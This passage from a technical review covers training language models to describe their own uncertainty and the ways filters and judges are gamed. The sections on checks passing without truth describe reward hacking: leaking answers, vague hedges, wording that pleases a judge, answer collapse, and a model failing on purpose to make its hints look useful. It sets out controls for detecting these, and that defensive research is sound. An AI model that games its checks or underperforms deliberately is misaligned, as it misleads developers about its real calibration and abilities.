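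Yi and colleagues found that a model generating images of handwritten digits improved greatly over 40 rounds before levelling off when the verifier was strong, but levelled off early or got worse when the verifier was weak. They also trained a 135-million-parameter language model to summarise news over 15 rounds, and it improved and then levelled off. The filter in that experiment compared each summary with a human-written reference, so the result doesn't show how a biased judge would affect a language model. A filter can also change the mix of descriptions that the model learns from, even when every description it accepts is true.

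### What to log, and when to stop

Developers need a set of test questions that is never used in training. They should sample answers to these questions in the same way every round, at the same temperature and without truncation. The table lists the measurements that would reveal the problems above.

| Measure each round | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, overall and for the most confident fifth | The second falls while the first holds steady |
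| Average intrinsic confidence and answer entropy | The model grows more consistent but no more accurate |
| Average decisiveness minus average intrinsic confidence | The difference moves away from zero |
| AUROC of stated confidence | It falls, which a new temperature will seldom repair |
| Share of a sample of old descriptions that still pass | It drops, so the old labels need replacing |
| Spread of the confidence labels in the training data | Nearly all the labels are the same |
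| Judge's verdicts on about 100 hand-labelled answers | They agree less with the human labels than before |

The spread of labels matters because a model can fit nearly constant labels by ignoring the question, which is how Cacioli explains the failed run on filtered data. Drift could have the same effect as that filter, because if the model becomes consistent on nearly every question, nearly all the new labels will be "certain".

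The test set has to be fairly large. With 600 questions, the accuracy of the most confident fifth of answers has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall of 5 points from one round to the next could easily be chance. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points.

A sensible rule is to stop when a round brings no improvement beyond the margin of error on a measure not used to select the training data, or when the most confident answers become less accurate. Developers should then return to the best earlier model, which may not be the latest. Two or three rounds will often be enough. Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration usually settled after the third round, and in *STaR-GATE* the measured advantage of the trained model's questions had disappeared by then.

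## How descriptions come to pass the checks without being true

If some false descriptions pass the behavioural check more often than true ones, each round of training teaches the model to write more of them. This is reward hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive. The filter's pass rate can't show when to stop training, because it tends to rise even when the descriptions get worse. Confidence can also drift without a filter, but here the filter is the cause.

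### How a filter changes the mix

Suppose a certain kind of description makes up a share *s* of the model's samples and passes the check with probability *a*, while the average pass rate of all samples is *A*. If the model fits the accepted descriptions perfectly, the share of that kind in the next round is

*s*′ = *s* × *a* / *A*.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the general result that fine-tuning a model on the outputs a verifier accepts fits it to its earlier distribution with the rejected outputs removed. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) uses the same idealised update to analyse mathematical reasoning. If pass rates stay constant, the share of each kind of output after *t* rounds is proportional to *s* × *a*^*t*, where *s* is its initial share and *a* is its pass rate.

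In an invented example, a model writes three kinds of description for problems like the triangle one. Specific, true descriptions, such as "I don't know how to find AB", pass half the time. Vague ones, such as "I'm not sure about some of the steps", pass 20% of the time. A few include the answer, such as "I don't know how to show that the area is 24", and pass 95% of the time because almost any explanation will confirm the number.

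| | Specific and true | Vague | Smuggles in the answer | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 42% |
| After round 1 | 72% | 17% | 11% | 50% |
| After round 2 | 72% | 7% | 22% | 58% |
| After round 3 | 62% | 2% | 36% | 65% |
| After round 4 | 48% | 1% | 52% | 73% |

The first round is an improvement because most of the descriptions that replace vague ones are true. After that, few vague descriptions are left, and smuggling descriptions increasingly replace true ones. The ratio of smuggling to true descriptions grows by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 every round. It starts at 1 to 12 and passes 1 in the fourth round. If it had started at 1 to 1,000, it would have passed 1 in the eleventh.

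Under this rule the overall pass rate never falls. Each round it rises by the variance of the pass rates divided by their average. In the first round that is 0.035/0.42, or about 8 percentage points. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for models that retrain on the samples people prefer. The expected reward rises in proportion to its variance until the reward reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. A rising pass rate therefore shows only that the model is learning whatever the filter selects.

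The concentration also occurs in real training, even though a model can't fit the data perfectly and the pass rates change as its abilities do. *SIFR* (2026) reports that repeated reward-weighted fine-tuning fails for flow models, which are used mainly to generate images, partly because the outputs cluster around those with the highest reward.

A filter that accepts nearly everything barely changes the training data. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model wrote 888 programs, and 887 passed a check that the code builds. Only 73 of those also passed a strict check that the program launches cleanly. If every program that built had been used for training, 92% of the training data would have been faulty.

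Developers can slow the takeover by adding trusted examples to every round. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which a fixed reference distribution supplies part of each training set. In the example above, if hand-checked true descriptions made up half of the data, the smuggling share would be under 5% after four rounds and would slowly shrink. With only 30% hand-checked data, the smuggling share would settle at about 37%. The break-even point is about 47%. Hand-checking that much data takes a lot of work, so it is usually better to lower the pass rate of false descriptions.

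### Leaking the answer or a key step

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in much the same way as a resolution test would. One model reads a problem and writes a short note about useful facts or procedures, and a second model tries to solve the problem using the note. The first model's reward is the second model's success rate. Qu and colleagues point out that the first model could earn a high reward by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in the note.

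They tell the model not to reveal the answer and have a judge model check that it hasn't. For their initial examples, they also gave each note to a model 16 times without the problem and confirmed that the model never reached the right answer. This test catches a note that states the triangle's area, but not one that says "AB is 6", because nobody can calculate the area from AB alone. Anyone who also has the problem only needs to multiply to get the answer.

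Searching for the answer has the same weakness. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) had a model rewrite correct solutions to stop just before the final step, then used a program to search them for the answer. Such rewrites suit research that deliberately gives models parts of a solution, but they would reveal too much in a resolution test.

The most thorough audit is in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write a hint for each image and question, and a commercial model then used the hint to answer the question. GPT-5 had written the training hints with access to the correct answers, so there was a real risk that the hints would reveal them. The researchers checked for such leaks in three ways.

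- They read 100 hints and found none that revealed or implied the answer. Classifiers given the hint and the answer options did no better than classifiers given only the options.
- They hid the image from the commercial model but left the hint. Accuracy was 24 to 44 points lower than with both.
- They looked at questions that the hint writer itself got wrong. The commercial model chose the hint writer's wrong answer no more often with the hint than without it.

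The last test also works well for descriptions of missing knowledge, because it detects even leaks that no text search would find. Developers can have the model that writes the explanations answer each problem, then check whether its mistakes appear in the tested model's answers. Accuracy close to 100% with the hint, even on the hardest problems, is a less direct sign of leakage.

An imperfect leak filter can be enough, depending on which leaks it misses. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the smuggling descriptions in the invented example. If it misses the rest at random, their pass rate falls from 0.95 to 0.19, and they nearly disappear. But if it always misses the same type, such as answers that are implied rather than stated, that type keeps its pass rate of 0.95 and starts from 1% of samples. It still overtakes the true descriptions, but in the seventh round instead of the fourth.

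### Information that would help on any problem

A model could write "I'm not sure I've checked each step" for every problem. If the explainer replies with advice on checking each step, accuracy may well rise, and the description would then pass even though it identifies nothing about the problem.

Hou and colleagues measured how much such general help improves answers. The table shows the percentage of originally wrong answers that became right in each condition.

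| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again, no hint | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| General instruction to use the visual evidence | 19% | 32% | 32% |
| Hint written for a different image | 21% | 12% | 30% |
| Hint written for this image | 49% | 62% | 46% |

For GPT-5 Nano, hints about the wrong image corrected nearly two thirds as many errors as the right hints. But the wrong hints also made some correct answers wrong, so they didn't raise overall accuracy for any of the three models. The right hints raised it by 3.8 to 7.7 points. A resolution test that uses only questions the model failed would therefore make the wrong hints look beneficial when they aren't. Developers should include questions the model sometimes answers correctly and count losses as well as gains.

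These are multiple-choice questions about photographs, where a second guess is often right, so a useless hint will probably correct fewer errors in open-ended mathematics. Developers can still use the same control design by testing, for each description, the explanation written for another problem on the same subject. Only the improvement over this substitute counts in the description's favour. This test is stricter than using an unrelated fact, because the substitute has the same style and length as the real explanation.

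Developers can also check whether the description fits the errors. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this solution, while one that recomputes every step rejects it. A resolution test also checks only final answers. In the earlier triangle example, "I don't know how to find AB" explains ten of the 12 wrong attempts, but "I'm not sure I've checked each step" doesn't single out any of them. If many descriptions pass the resolution test but few match the step where the attempts went wrong, the model has probably learned to ask for general help.

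### Vague statements that are never wrong

A vague answer can get a perfect faithfulness score. In the bridge example, where the samples are split between 1912 and 1915, "It was likely 1912" scores 0.95. "It was in the 1910s" contradicts none of the ten samples, so its intrinsic confidence is 1. It also has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1, and it scores 1.00. "It was in the last thousand years" would score the same. Training a model on this score alone would therefore reward ever broader answers.

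*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a hedge as a set of possible answers, which lets a model give a less specific answer that is more likely to be right. For many purposes, "in the 1910s" is more useful than "likely 1912". But the broader answer becomes an evasion when the model would say 1912 every time and still gives only the decade.

If a model's statements exclude fewer and fewer possible answers while their faithfulness stays high, that is a sign the model is passing the checks by being vague. For dates, developers can log the average number of years that a statement allows. They can correct the problem by also rewarding specificity, for example by choosing the narrowest of several equally faithful statements, or by requiring the model to name one answer before it hedges.

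How often vague descriptions pass a resolution test depends on how much the explainer explains. If a model writes "I don't understand the figure", the explainer might describe the similar triangles, set up the ratio and work out AB. If such full explanations raised the pass rate of vague descriptions from 0.2 to 0.6 in the invented example, then after four rounds 37% of the descriptions would be vague, 33% would include the answer, and 30% would be specific and true. Limiting each explanation to a single step prevents much of this, because the explainer then has to guess which step a vague description refers to.

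### Wording that pleases the judge

Some checks depend on a judge model, for instance to decide which missing fact comes earliest in the reasoning or whether a summary matches the samples. Even an accurate judge may be biased toward certain phrasings, and the filter will select for them.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of divergence in models that are now old. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays and also acted as the judge, scoring each version and suggesting changes. Over five revisions, the judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores fell at the end. The judge and the human raters both saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 showed the same problem to a lesser degree.

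Pan and colleagues think that a shared history led the essay's author and its judge to misread the marking criteria in the same ways. When the two saw different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was no longer statistically significant. Another copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones, so the cause was not simply that a model did the scoring.

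No training took place in this experiment, so it shows how a judge can go wrong but not how fast a model would learn to exploit one. An easy precaution is to show the judge each description on its own, without earlier rounds or the author's instructions. Developers can also have a program reduce each description to a standard form, such as "missing: length of AB", so that the judge never sees the original phrasing. The warning sign is a widening gap between the judge's scores and human scores for the same descriptions.

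Using two judges helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose ordinary true descriptions pass either judge 60% of the time, while a rare flattering phrase passes one judge 90% of the time and the other 30%. With only the lenient judge, the phrase becomes 1.5 times as common each round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies retraining in which one of two reward functions, picked at random, makes each selection. Under that scheme, the phrase would stay equally rare. If descriptions had to pass both judges, and the judges erred independently, the phrase would become a quarter less common each round. But if both judges passed the phrase 90% of the time, requiring both would make it 2.25 times as common each round, which is worse than using one judge.

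### Answers that change to fit the description

A description of the model's behaviour can also become accurate because the behaviour changes. This happens most simply when the model gives the same answer every time, because describing it as "certain" is then always faithful.

The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning that directly rewards agreement among a model's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one, without checking whether it was correct. When the model trained on about 17,400 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with ordinary training on correct answers, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly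 random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

The collapse is consistent with a proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. A model that answers 1912 in 70% of samples would come to answer it in all of them, even if the bridge opened in 1915. *From the Inside Out* found that when Qwen2.5-7B was tested on the AIME 2024 competition, agreement among samples rose much faster than in training on the correct answers, but accuracy didn't rise with it.

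Rahman, Shen and colleagues tested more models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026). Majority voting helped only a model already trained on a large amount of mathematics. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions at first, then collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Rewarding a model's certainty in its own answers instead of using a vote led to collapse in every setting. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning allowed a small Llama model to benefit from majority voting, so the danger depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

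Training on descriptions puts weaker pressure on the answers, because a model can get a perfect faithfulness score by reporting its uncertainty accurately. But uniform answers still make it easier to score well, because the model then has to learn only one confidence level instead of estimating a different one for each answer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it ended up giving the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. Such a model would always describe itself as "certain", and developers who measured only accuracy and faithfulness would see nothing wrong.

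A correctness term in the reward is not a full defence, since Qwen3-8B lost accuracy after training on random questions. The reward weights in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* ensure that an unfaithful response never earns more in total than a faithful one, so a faithful wrong answer can earn more than an unfaithful right one. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B instead on the questions where it was least faithful, its accuracy still fell from 55% to 36%. Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy with either set of questions. A drop in accuracy is a good reason to compare the answers from before and after training, as Eikema and colleagues did, though it doesn't prove that the answers became more uniform.

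Shafayat and colleagues saw two warning signs at the moment of collapse. The reward suddenly jumped, and so did the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. They also found three remedies:

- Take the majority answers from the original model before training and keep them fixed. This made training much more stable, with about the same peak performance.
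- Set aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and stop when accuracy on them peaks.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems, which developers can identify without correct answers by how often the samples agree. This delayed the collapse considerably.

Fixed labels probably work because their errors can't grow. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in their training data with each model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, performance barely fell with up to 30% of the labels wrong. A moderate number of fixed errors is much less harmful than labels that change with the model. For descriptions, this favours measuring intrinsic confidence once, on the original model, and training only the description, although the labels still become outdated if the model's answers change.

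*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes newer safeguards. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. Co-Rewarding compares answers across related questions and uses a teacher model that changes slowly. Both make it harder for a wrong majority to become established, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

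The model could also fail on purpose after saying it would fail. Suppose developers reward a description by how much accuracy rises when the model receives the missing information. In the triangle example, accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.75, a gain of 0.35. If the model got every unaided attempt wrong but still reached 0.75 with help, the gain would be 0.75, and "I don't know how to find AB" would look more than twice as informative. Supervised examples that contain a description followed by a wrong answer can cause the same problem, since they teach the model to answer wrongly after saying what it lacks.

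The closest documented case is a model deliberately giving wrong answers when it is trained with numerical confidence rewards. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that a model can do it on some questions while answering others normally, so overall accuracy could hide it. Developers should separately measure unaided accuracy on the questions for which the model describes a gap. A fall there while accuracy elsewhere stays steady is the sign of this behavior.

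The remedy is to remove the benefit of failing. Qu and colleagues reward the problem-solving model only when its answer is right. Hou and colleagues never train the model that answers, and their hint writer loses a full point whenever a hint turns a right answer into a wrong one. A developer who needs one model to both write hints and answer can measure the gain from hints on a frozen copy of the original model, because training can't lower that copy's unaided accuracy.

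### Control tests

No single control catches all of these exploits. The table lists four that developers can combine.

| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo hint: the explanation written for another problem | General help; gains from longer prompts or second guesses | Leaks, which beat any placebo |
| Held-out check: a test that never selects training data | Tricks that work only on the training check | Weaknesses that both checks share |
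| Frozen copy of the original model | Uniform answers and deliberate failures in the trained model | Leaks, general help and outdated descriptions |
| Human audit of accepted descriptions | Stated answers, empty phrases and repeated wording | Rare exploits, and plausible descriptions that are false |

Testing a placebo as well doubles the number of answers to sample, and the difference between the two gains is noisier than either gain. Developers can save computation by running placebos on a random tenth of the accepted descriptions. If the placebos pass nearly as often as the real descriptions, the training check needs a higher threshold.

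Held-out checks work best when they are a different kind of check from the one used in training. If training uses accuracy with a hint, the held-out check could test whether the description matches the step where failed attempts go wrong, or whether the same hint still helps after the numbers in the problem change. A second resolution test with the same explainer would have the same leaks as the first. A held-out check also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between training runs, because this too selects for descriptions that pass the check.

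The frozen copy is most informative when developers also test the description on the current model. If a description passes on the frozen copy but fails on the current model, the model has probably learned what it was missing, and the description is out of date. If it passes only on the current model, developers should check whether the model's answers have changed to fit the description. Using the frozen copy alone would keep rewarding the model for describing gaps it no longer has.

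Human audits can easily miss rare exploits. Hou and colleagues found no leaks in 100 descriptions, but the true rate could still be about 3%. In the invented example, smuggling descriptions that started at 3% would overtake the true ones in the fifth round.

Before any training, developers can make an audit much more sensitive by testing each description four times with fresh answers and reading those that pass every time. This works because each kind's share among the original descriptions that would pass *t* independent tests is proportional to *s* × *a*^*t*, as is its share after *t* rounds. Out of 1,000 descriptions in the example, about 79 would pass all four tests, and 41 of those would leak the answer. Retesting removes descriptions that passed by luck, but it also raises the proportion that pass by leaking the answer, so someone has to read what is left before the model trains on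 it.

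## Whether the training teaches self-knowledge or a shortcut

A model can legitimately pass every check and still have learned only a rule about questions, such as hedging when a name is rare, which Yona and colleagues warned about. Such a rule works about as well as self-knowledge on familiar questions, but it is likely to fail when the questions change or further training changes the model.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) suggests two tests for a model that has learned to predict whether it will answer correctly. One is whether its predictions stay accurate on very different questions, where surface clues from training are unlikely to help. The other is whether it predicts its own success better than a second model trained on the same data about the first.

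### What ten models learned

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Whole topics were left out of the training data, so a model might be trained on biology and law and tested on history and philosophy. The training target was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option.

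Before training, the models' stated percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation on the missing topics was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from a change of format, since the first figure is based on written percentages and the second on a probe of the model's final activations. The fine-tuned copy also can no longer answer questions, so the original model must answer them. The experiment therefore shows what information training can extract from a model, but not that the model can state it in words alongside an answer.

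Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and output consistency to see what it followed. Output consistency is 1 minus the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all options are equally likely and 1 means the model always picks the same one. For example, if a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

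The table shows how closely the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed each quantity.

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new category | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model was much too confident wherever it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

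Arithmetic differs because the new category, easy multiplication, is very similar to training categories such as easy addition and medium multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the more the confidence reflected consistency.

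The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later, and that learning didn't carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues describe consistency as first-person knowledge, which the model gets from its own state, and accuracy as third-person knowledge, the kind an observer could gain by watching the model fail at particular subjects.

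The probe might simply have picked up the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same final activations, so Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, and on arithmetic, confidence no longer followed accuracy much more closely than it followed consistency. On science and medicine, confidence still followed consistency.

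This is fairly good news for faithfulness, since even training on accuracy teaches the model a signal of consistency that carries over to new subjects, but it is bad news for calibration, because the model doesn't detect consistent errors outside the subjects it trained on. That may also explain why Bani-Harouni and colleagues' rewards outperformed agreement among samples on trivia, which the model was trained on, but didn't improve calibration on common-sense questions.

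These correlations don't prove that a model is reading its own internal state. Suppose a predictor can distinguish easy questions from hard ones but can't identify which of the model's confident answers are wrong. Its estimates would also correlate more strongly with the model's consistency than with its accuracy, and another model might make equally good estimates from the question alone. Yax and colleagues didn't train another model on the same data, so "first-person" is an interpretation of the results.

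### Why summaries did not transfer

Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B to summarise its possible answers without sampling them first. They trained it on 10,000 good summaries it had written with its own sampled answers in the prompt. For preference training, they used these summaries as the preferred responses and the model's plain answers as the rejected ones. The table gives SelfReflect scores (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better) for training on Natural Questions.

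| Training | Training questions | New questions, same dataset | Questions from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain answer) | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| Supervised, 5 epochs | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| Supervised, 20 epochs | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| Preference, 20 epochs | 96 | 96 | 97 |

Supervised training improved the score on the training questions by up to six points, about as much as most models gain from summarising real samples. The score on new questions improved by only two points after five epochs, and that gain had disappeared by the tenth. Training on TriviaQA also improved the score on the training questions by up to six points, but did not improve it on new questions from that dataset. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorised individual summaries.

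Preference training alone didn't help even on the training questions, possibly because it always treated the plain answer as the worse response, even when that answer was already the best summary.

Trained confidence scores seem to transfer better than summaries, but the evidence is mixed. The RLMF models were trained on one dataset and did well on average across ten. In the same comparison, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning scored lower than a model can score by always hedging moderately. *CritiCal* (2025) trained models on questions that need several steps of reasoning and tested them on mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning on confidence made calibration worse but training on written critiques of the confidence improved it.

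The difference may arise because hedging requires only the concentration of the answers, while summarizing requires the answers themselves. Yax and colleagues' results support the first part of this explanation, since concentration was the quantity that transferred. The second part is less certain, because models do have some access to their alternative answers.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tests this access with an experiment called the Second Chance Game. Researchers told a model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose again. When the four models whose probabilities were available changed their answers, they picked their original second choice in 44% to 73% of cases. Picking at random from the three remaining options would give 33%. But the prompt listed all the options, whereas a model summarising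 its answers to an open question has to produce those answers itself.

Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour. If a model asked for an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, then when asked what the second letter of its answer would be, it should reply "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Training cut the average gap between such predictions and the model's real behaviour from 23.0 to 8.7, although the training data contained only its most likely answers. A different model trained on the same data still had a gap of 21.3.

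The model could show this apparent knowledge of the whole answer distribution by working out one possible answer each time and reporting its second letter. Each prediction is a single letter, and the match appears only over many predictions, so no single response has to contain the alternatives. A summary has to list several answers and their weights at once. The explanation is therefore probably right in a narrower form: models fail to learn how to put the distribution into one response.

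These experiments used different models, data and measures, so the comparison is indirect. A direct test would train one model on a single set of samples to report its confidence in its main answer, the number of different answers it gives, and its second most common answer. If the model fails on new topics only when reporting its second most common answer, the difficulty is in reporting which answers the distribution contains.

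### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model with privileged access can use information about itself that an outsider can't get from the model's past behaviour. To test for this access, researchers train the model and an outsider on the same data about the model, then compare their predictions on new questions.

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and other models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. The questions were about simple properties of short outputs, such as the second letter of a word or whether a number was even, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's. GPT-4o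 also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama predicted GPT-4o's.

The advantage disappeared when predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, for example when a user asks "Are you sure?" A trained model did no better than always guessing the most common result when it predicted properties of its own long outputs, such as the sentiment of a review. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes the start of its answer internally and determines the property from that, which would work for one word but not for a whole review.

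In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on correctness, which matters more for describing uncertainty. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each would answer exam questions correctly. When both models could see the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the question, they predicted it about equally well.

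| What the models predicted | The model itself | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's short outputs (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short outputs (Binder and colleagues) | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether Llama 3.1 70B would give in to pressure (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Whether Llama 3 70B would answer correctly (Xiao and colleagues) | 77.6% | 78.2% |

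Xiao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined records of eight models. On average, it predicted each model's correctness 2.2 percentage points better than a predictor trained on that model's records alone. It generalized well to models it hadn't seen, but less well to new datasets. Much of what makes a question hard for one model therefore makes it hard for others.

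Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found why a real advantage from using a model's own activations could go unnoticed. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or another one as it read the question. Across all questions, both kinds of probe did about equally well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that detects whether the other model knows the answer is usually right about the target model too.

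They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of the model's own activations had a consistent advantage of about 5%, but on mathematics they had none. This makes sense if the private information is whether the model has stored a particular fact, whereas any model can estimate the difficulty of a calculation from its text. The factual advantage also grew in the later layers, which fits gradual recall from memory.

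Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, report a larger advantage on a different task. They took features of Llama 3.1 8B, which are directions in its activations that respond to something specific, such as city names. They inserted each feature into a model, either Llama itself or Qwen3-8B, and trained that model to describe what activates the feature. A judge gave Llama's descriptions of new features 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for Qwen's. On whole activations, which were not in the training data, Llama scored 50 and Qwen 21 on another measure.

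But two close relatives of the target, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, scored about as well as the target on the features and nearly as well on whole activations. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 13 on whole activations, and 34 when the researchers first taught it to translate the target's activations into its own. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using the same internal format, which the close relatives share. The explainers also received the activation as input, while a model describing its uncertainty has to find the relevant information by itself.

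The Delegate Game, also from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, tests how models use their confidence without asking them to describe it. For each question, a model can answer or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen, aiming to maximise the team's score. Eight of 11 models from 2025 or earlier gained by choosing when to delegate on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Only two did on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options.

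Some of that difference comes from poor thresholds, as when a model passes on nearly everything. Correlating the decision to answer with whether the model had earlier got the question right takes this into account. The correlation peaked at 0.32, where 1 would mean that the model always knew whether it could answer. Even 0.32 may overstate self-knowledge, because features such as question length also predict success. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) reports that most models' decisions still reflected their earlier uncertainty after statistical controls for such features. Neither study tested whether another model could make the same decisions equally well, so the results show that models can act on a sense of difficulty, but not that this sense is private to them.

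Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence of self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that outside models predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour, and each judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same claims. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models from a record of their behaviour (average correlation 0.28) better than they predicted themselves from the same record (0.19). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models estimate their own sampling temperature no better than they estimate other models'.

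The evidence favours a limited form of privileged access. It appears when the model can compute a short answer internally, or when the question is whether a particular fact is in its memory, but is small or absent for mathematics and broad patterns of behaviour. This access need not involve awareness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than others do, but it doesn't count this as evidence of introspection because it attributes the advantage to the models' access to their own learned concepts.

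A shortcut is often good enough, since users benefit from an accurate warning however the model produces it. The difference between self-knowledge and a shortcut matters most after the model changes. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had already learned to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had therefore partly adjusted to the change without new self-prediction labels, which a fixed rule about its old behaviour couldn't do.

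### Using other models to catch consistent errors

Privileged access to its own state doesn't help a model much when that state contains no sign of a mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

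The AUROCs below measure how well several methods distinguish correct answers from each kind of error by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in meaning among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one of a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

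Sampling does slightly worse than chance at detecting consistent errors because the sampled answers barely vary when a model makes one, but do vary on some questions it gets right. The second model helps because models often make different consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error.

A larger second model raised the score more. On errors made by Qwen2.5 7B, that model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations. A developer who can run a much stronger model could instead ask it the question, though having it read an existing answer takes less compute than having it write a new one.

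*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of the answers, so its method also works with models whose activations aren't public. The method measures how similar in meaning a model's answers are to one another, subtracts how similar they are to the answers of a few other models, and adds the difference to an ordinary measure of the model's inconsistency.

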